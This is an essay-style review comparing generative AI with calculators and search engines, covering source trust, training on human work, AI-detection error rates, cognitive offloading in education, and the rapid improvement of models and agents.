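Sundin (2025), in *Theorising notions of searching, (re)sources and evaluation*, cites the information scientist Patrick Wilson's three grounds for trusting a text: who wrote it, where it was published, and whether it seems plausible given what the reader already knows. A reader can use the first two without knowing the subject. Sundin argues that text from a language model leaves only the third, which helps least when the reader knows little about the subject. For example, an officer who has never heard of early-repayment charges will find a memo that omits them plausible.

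Hurley collected librarians' early reactions to Google and Wikipedia and contrasts those tools with ChatGPT. Librarians worried that Google let people reach pages by almost anyone, and that almost anyone could write for Wikipedia. ChatGPT instead combines the work of countless authors into one voice, so readers can't tell whose work they are relying on. Some critics called Google an oracle because students believed whatever they found there, but Hurley thinks the word fits ChatGPT much better. He thinks librarians, who used to teach students to ask who had written a page, will now have to teach them how the whole system produces its answers.

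Hurley also contrasts the librarians' own expertise in the two periods. When web search was new, a librarian was probably the best searcher most people could ask, because years of searching databases had taught librarians much of what they needed to know. They have no such head start in writing requests for a language model, and anyone who wants advice on that can search for it. If Hurley is right, librarians can't as easily repeat their earlier move from answering questions to teaching search, though they still know more than most people about judging sources.

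He also wrote in 2023 that no major scholarly database took requests the way ChatGPT does, so skill with one would not carry over to the other. That part of his argument is out of date because vendors have since added AI assistants to library search systems.

Search engines have also been moving from links to answers for years, which blurs the contrast between search and generative AI. Sundin traces the change at Google. Before 2012, some librarians criticized Google because it could give only links. That year, Google began showing panels of facts beside its results, and in 2016 it began placing extracts from pages above them, so a user could read a pancake recipe without visiting the site it came from. The panels and extracts still had identifiable sources. Google now also puts summaries written by a language model at the top.

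The summaries include links, so a careful reader can still check the sources. But Sundin expects many readers to stop at the summary, and Melumad and Yun's experiments with web links suggest he is right. He also notes that readers used to evaluate the pages that the search engine chose and ranked, but the search engine now does some of that evaluation when it writes a summary. Any comparison between ChatGPT and Google therefore depends on whether Google was showing these summaries at the time.

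Text from a language model can still be traced to whoever publishes it. Sundin argues that a company or newspaper that publishes such text becomes its source and is accountable for the content. Similarly, the director who receives the loan memo can ask the finance officer to defend it. This gives the director some protection if the officer has checked the memo rather than just signed it.

### Built from practitioners' own work

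Language models depend on what practitioners have written, whereas VisiCalc could add up a column without accountants' old ledgers. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) describes a supply chain that begins with books, artwork, software and other human work. Developers train models on this work, and the models produce outputs that recombine patterns from it. When writers object that nobody asked for their consent, they mean consent to this use of their work.

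Like generative AI, search engines depend on what other people write. But a search engine sends readers to the pages it finds, which gives people a reason to keep writing them. A generative model can answer a question without sending the reader to those pages. Kallel and El Louadi cite a study of Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions, which found that the number of questions fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release, relative to similar sites and to regions where access to ChatGPT was restricted.

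If programmers stop publishing their solutions, later programmers and models have less to learn from. Kallel and El Louadi caution that the discussion may have moved to private chats and company websites instead of disappearing. If so, programmers elsewhere still can't read it. Neither calculators nor spreadsheets created this problem.

Objectors did not foresee that their work would be used to train generative AI. Many people criticised Michael Gorman's attack on Google's book scanning, but Hurley found none who suggested that the scans might train a machine that could summarise Gorman's books.

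### The dispute over difference in kind

Ardito (2023), in *Contra generative AI detection in higher education assessments*, writes that generative AI is "more disruptive, but not conceptually different" from the calculator. When mathematics lecturers want to test something that a calculator can do, they hold a supervised test without calculators rather than trying to detect afterwards whether a student used one at home.

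He wants universities to treat AI in the same way, partly because software that claims to detect AI writing makes mistakes. Even if it wrongly flagged only 1 percent of honest essays, a student who wrote 70 of them would have a 1 − 0.99⁷⁰, or about 50 percent, chance of at least one false accusation. Ardito then sorts learning objectives by what should happen to them. These are some of his examples:

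| What to do with the objective | Calculators | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Drop or reduce it | Working out logarithms from tables; drawing geometric figures by hand | Tests of memory; emphasis on style and spelling |
| Adapt it | Solving polynomial equations; harder exercises that need a calculator | Traditional essays; creative writing |
| Keep it and test it under supervision | Basic arithmetic; calculus | Critical thinking; developing an argument; problem solving |

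Although the two columns look alike, the calculator column covers parts of one subject, while the generative AI column covers much of what universities assess in every subject. Novelists and translators would also object to seeing style in the top row, since style is a large part of what people pay them for.

Ardito acknowledges in a footnote that the parallel fails in one respect. A lecturer can get round a calculator by asking students to explain their method, or by using numbers too large for it. Neither works against a language model, which can write the explanation and answer most questions a student could.

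Lodge, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *It's not like a calculator*, argue that the calculator is a poor guide to generative AI because people can relate to generative AI in several ways. Glessmer (2026), in *Currently reading Lodge et al. (2023)*, explains their scheme, which classifies uses by whether a person works alone or together with the system, and whether the system takes over mental work or extends what the person can do. The calculator belongs in only one of the four resulting combinations, where a person working alone hands over part of the work, while generative AI can appear in all four. On this view, a finance officer who has a model add up the interest is using it like a calculator, but one who argues with it for an hour about the company's plans is not.

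Lodge later made the point more sharply with Leslie Loble in *Artificial intelligence, cognitive offloading and implications for education* (2026), which says that AI "is not a simple tool like a calculator or a search engine", because students can now hand over analysis, synthesis and creation. Lodge and Loble argue that cognitive offloading helps when it removes effort that isn't part of what the student is trying to learn, such as checking grammar while learning to build an argument. It does harm when it removes the effort through which the student would have learned, such as when AI writes the whole essay.

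This distinction is useful, but it does not separate AI from calculators as cleanly as they suggest. A nine-year-old who uses a calculator for 7 × 9 also skips the effort that would have taught the multiplication table. Whether offloading does harm depends on what the person is supposed to be learning. A calculator can let people skip the main work only in arithmetic and some mathematics, while a language model can let them skip it in almost any subject, including the reasoning that connects the arithmetic to a decision.

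Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026) also treat worries about AI as part of the older debate about offloading. They distinguish learned skills, which depend on knowledge, from basic cognitive abilities. Under that distinction, a finance officer who stopped comparing loans could lose the skill without becoming less intelligent. This counts against the most sweeping fears about AI, but people who make a living from the skill still have reason to worry.

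The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest. Ardito accepts that AI is more disruptive, and Lodge and Loble count using a calculator as cognitive offloading. They disagree more seriously about knowledge. Ardito would reduce tests of memory, while Lodge and Loble argue that factual knowledge matters more than before, because people need it to notice when a fluent answer is wrong. The loan memo supports Lodge and Loble's argument, since only someone who knows that early-repayment charges exist will look for them.

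Whether generative AI differs "in kind" from the earlier tools is partly a question of words, so it is more useful to ask whether the methods that made calculators acceptable still work. Supervised exams do, because an invigilator can exclude a chatbot as well as a calculator. But most offices don't hold exams, and a director who asks for a memo wants good advice, not proof that the officer could have written it alone. The calculator's history therefore gives much less guidance for work outside the exam hall.

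### A moving target

The TI-84 Plus has hardly changed since 2004, so a teacher who used one in 2005 still has a fair idea of what it can do. Experience with AI goes out of date much faster. On 9 September 2026, GPT-6 Astra was tied for the top score on Artificial Analysis's overall index (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Ten weeks later, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol matched Astra's score at about 15 percent of the cost per task.

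Agents have also become better at longer tasks. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, without help, 46 percent of their assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. Success rates by type of work ranged from 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users to 79 percent for monitoring training runs. These are tasks inside an AI company, so rates might be quite different in an insurance office or a library.

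An improvement of that size can make an agent worth using when it wasn't before. Suppose a task takes three hours by hand, and checking the agent's attempt takes one hour. If the attempt fails, the worker does the task by hand. At March's success rate of 23 percent, the average time is 1 + 0.77 × 3 = 3.3 hours, so a worker who tried the agent then and gave up would have been right to. At October's rate of 46 percent, the average is 1 + 0.54 × 3 = 2.6 hours, so the same worker would save time by using it.

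Many criticisms of AI have become outdated as the models have improved. Ardito recalls that until September 2023, people commonly advised lecturers to put pictures in their assignments because the available models could read only text. Then OpenAI released a version of GPT-4 that could read pictures. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one to a hard question from its AA-Omniscience test. By fall 2026, the leading models were getting far more questions right than wrong, even after the company had removed those that had become too easy.

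Reassurances go out of date just as quickly, though supporters of the argument from precedent mention this less often. Most of the workers in Google's 2023 workshops expected AI to do menial tasks, and as late as July 2025 Sam Altman said that it could not handle tasks as long as those people can manage. Both are now weaker reasons to feel safe. Likewise, a study that finds no effect on jobs or skills is evidence about the models people were using at the time.

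Better models would make mistakes rarer but no easier to notice, and people can also become less careful about checking as the models improve. A finance officer who finds a mistake in every fifth memo will keep reading carefully, but one who finds a mistake in every two-hundredth may stop, and the director may then act on the memo that leaves out the charge.

The claims that last longest do not depend on how good the models are. A novelist who objects that a company used her books without permission has the same complaint whether the model writes badly or well. On the other side, Ardito's case for supervised exams also holds if AI improves, because it assumes that students have a tool that can do the work for them.
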